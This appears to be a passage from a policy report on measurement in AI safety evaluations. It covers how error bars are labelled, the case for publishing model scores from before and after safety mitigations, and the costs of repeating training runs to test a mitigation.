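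A description of error bars can also be too vague to show which sources of random variation they include. Arawjo quotes Anthropic's description of some recent results, "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems", and points out that it doesn't specify whether the bars are standard errors or confidence intervals. If the phrase means that Anthropic resampled only the answers to each problem, the bars show how uncertain the accuracy is on that particular set of problems and exclude the variation that comes from choosing the set.

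Arawjo found one report with clearly labelled 95 per cent intervals, from the evaluation group METR. Government evaluators also use them. A chart in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares several models' success at developing software exploits and labels its bars as 95 per cent intervals. These labels are useful, but they don't show what any safeguard contributed to the scores.

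### Scores before and after a mitigation

To judge a safeguard's effect, readers need results from the model without it. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, argues that companies should publish evaluations from before and after they add their safety measures. The earlier results show how much harm is possible if someone gets round the safeguards or steals the model. The later results show whether the safeguards work under attack. If a model looks safe only because it lacks dangerous knowledge, nobody can tell without the later results whether its safeguards would be good enough for a more capable successor.

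In July 2025, they found that practice varied widely. For its o1 model, OpenAI had published results both from versions that seldom refused requests and with safeguards in place. Anthropic had tested versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 that seldom refused requests, but had not published results with safeguards in place. Google had published only results with safeguards in place for Gemini 1.5, and DeepSeek had published no safety evaluation for R1. These models are all old now, so the findings describe early practice and may not match what the companies do today.

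Bowen and colleagues tried the idea on four models. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they measured dangerous knowledge with chemistry questions too harmless to trigger a refusal. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make.

| Model | Correct on chemistry questions | Complied with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
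| o1 | 70–75% | below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | below 15% |

GPT-4o and o1 showed about the same level of knowledge, but GPT-4o complied far more often, which a table of knowledge alone would have missed. A table of compliance alone would have made o1 look no more dangerous than Gemini.

The two columns still don't show the effect of a mitigation, because they measure different things. GPT-4o's safeguards might have cut compliance from 90 per cent to 50, or they might have done nothing. To find out, a company would have to put the same dangerous requests to the model with and without the safeguard, as Cartagena and Teixeira did with their safety paragraph. If the company adds several safeguards at once, one pair of scores shows only their combined effect. A rule requiring before-and-after results should therefore also require that both come from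 the same test and that the company name the safeguard that changed between them.

Bowen and colleagues also want government institutes to have access to models without safeguards to check the companies' figures. At a minimum, the researchers want companies to disclose whether a model exceeds a preset danger threshold. That would help a regulator judge the risk, but yes-or-no results from before and after a mitigation would be too coarse to estimate its effect.

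### Training runs and new models

The guidance that deals with chance in most detail stops at the questions:

| Guidance | Answers | Questions | Training runs | Choice of models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 800-3, benchmark accuracy | included | not included | not included | not included |
| AI 800-3, generalized accuracy | included | included | not included | not included |
| AI 800-2 draft, the two sources in the Princeton letter | included | included | not included | not included |
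| Anthropic's five recommendations | included | included | not included | not included |

None of the standards in this table requires developers to retrain a model, or to test a mitigation on more than one model, before claiming that the mitigation works. The lack of a retraining requirement matters little for a prompt or filter in one named model, because there is no training to repeat. For a training method, an interval that ignores variation between training runs can be badly misleading. Suppose the developer in the earlier example, where the standard error was 1.24 points, trained the model once with the method and once without. If scores vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 3.1 points, the true standard error is about 4.6 points. A nominal 95 per cent interval based on the 1.24-point standard error would contain the method's true effect only about 41 per cent of the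 time.

Developers could reasonably object to a rule that fills these gaps by requiring more runs. Three training runs with a method and three without, on each of six models, make 36 runs. If each took the 120 GPU-hours that the largest RealGuard model needed, the total would be 4,320 GPU-hours. Repeating the pretraining of a 7-billion-parameter model 36 times would take about 540,000 GPU-hours. A large company might easily manage the smaller total, but few university groups could, and hardly anyone would use the larger one to test one mitigation. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science describes the use of evaluation versions that need fewer resources as an open research question.

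A strict rule also delays safeguards that work, because users go without them while the developer repeats the tests. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends, like the threshold for a claim, on how much harm would come from accepting a safeguard that fails and how much from holding back one that works. A developer could switch on a low-risk safeguard at once and describe the evidence as provisional, but not if the decision to release the model depends on that safeguard.

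Disclosure would cost much less than extra training. In the spirit of Martino Lena's taxonomy, a developer could state how many models and training runs it tested, how many versions of the mitigation it tried, when it decided to stop, and which sources of random variation its uncertainty intervals include. Readers who learned that each model was trained only once could then treat the intervals with caution. Disclosure wouldn't make weak evidence stronger, however, and a company might keep disclosing that it did a single run instead of paying for a second.

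A company can update or withdraw a model it hosts before outside researchers have finished with it, which makes some repeats impossible whatever the budget. Publishing full transcripts, which the AI 800-2 draft lists as an emerging practice, lets other people rescore the old answers but not collect new ones. Anyone can keep a copy of a model with downloadable weights, so requiring later repeats would favour research on those models and leave models that only companies host less thoroughly tested.
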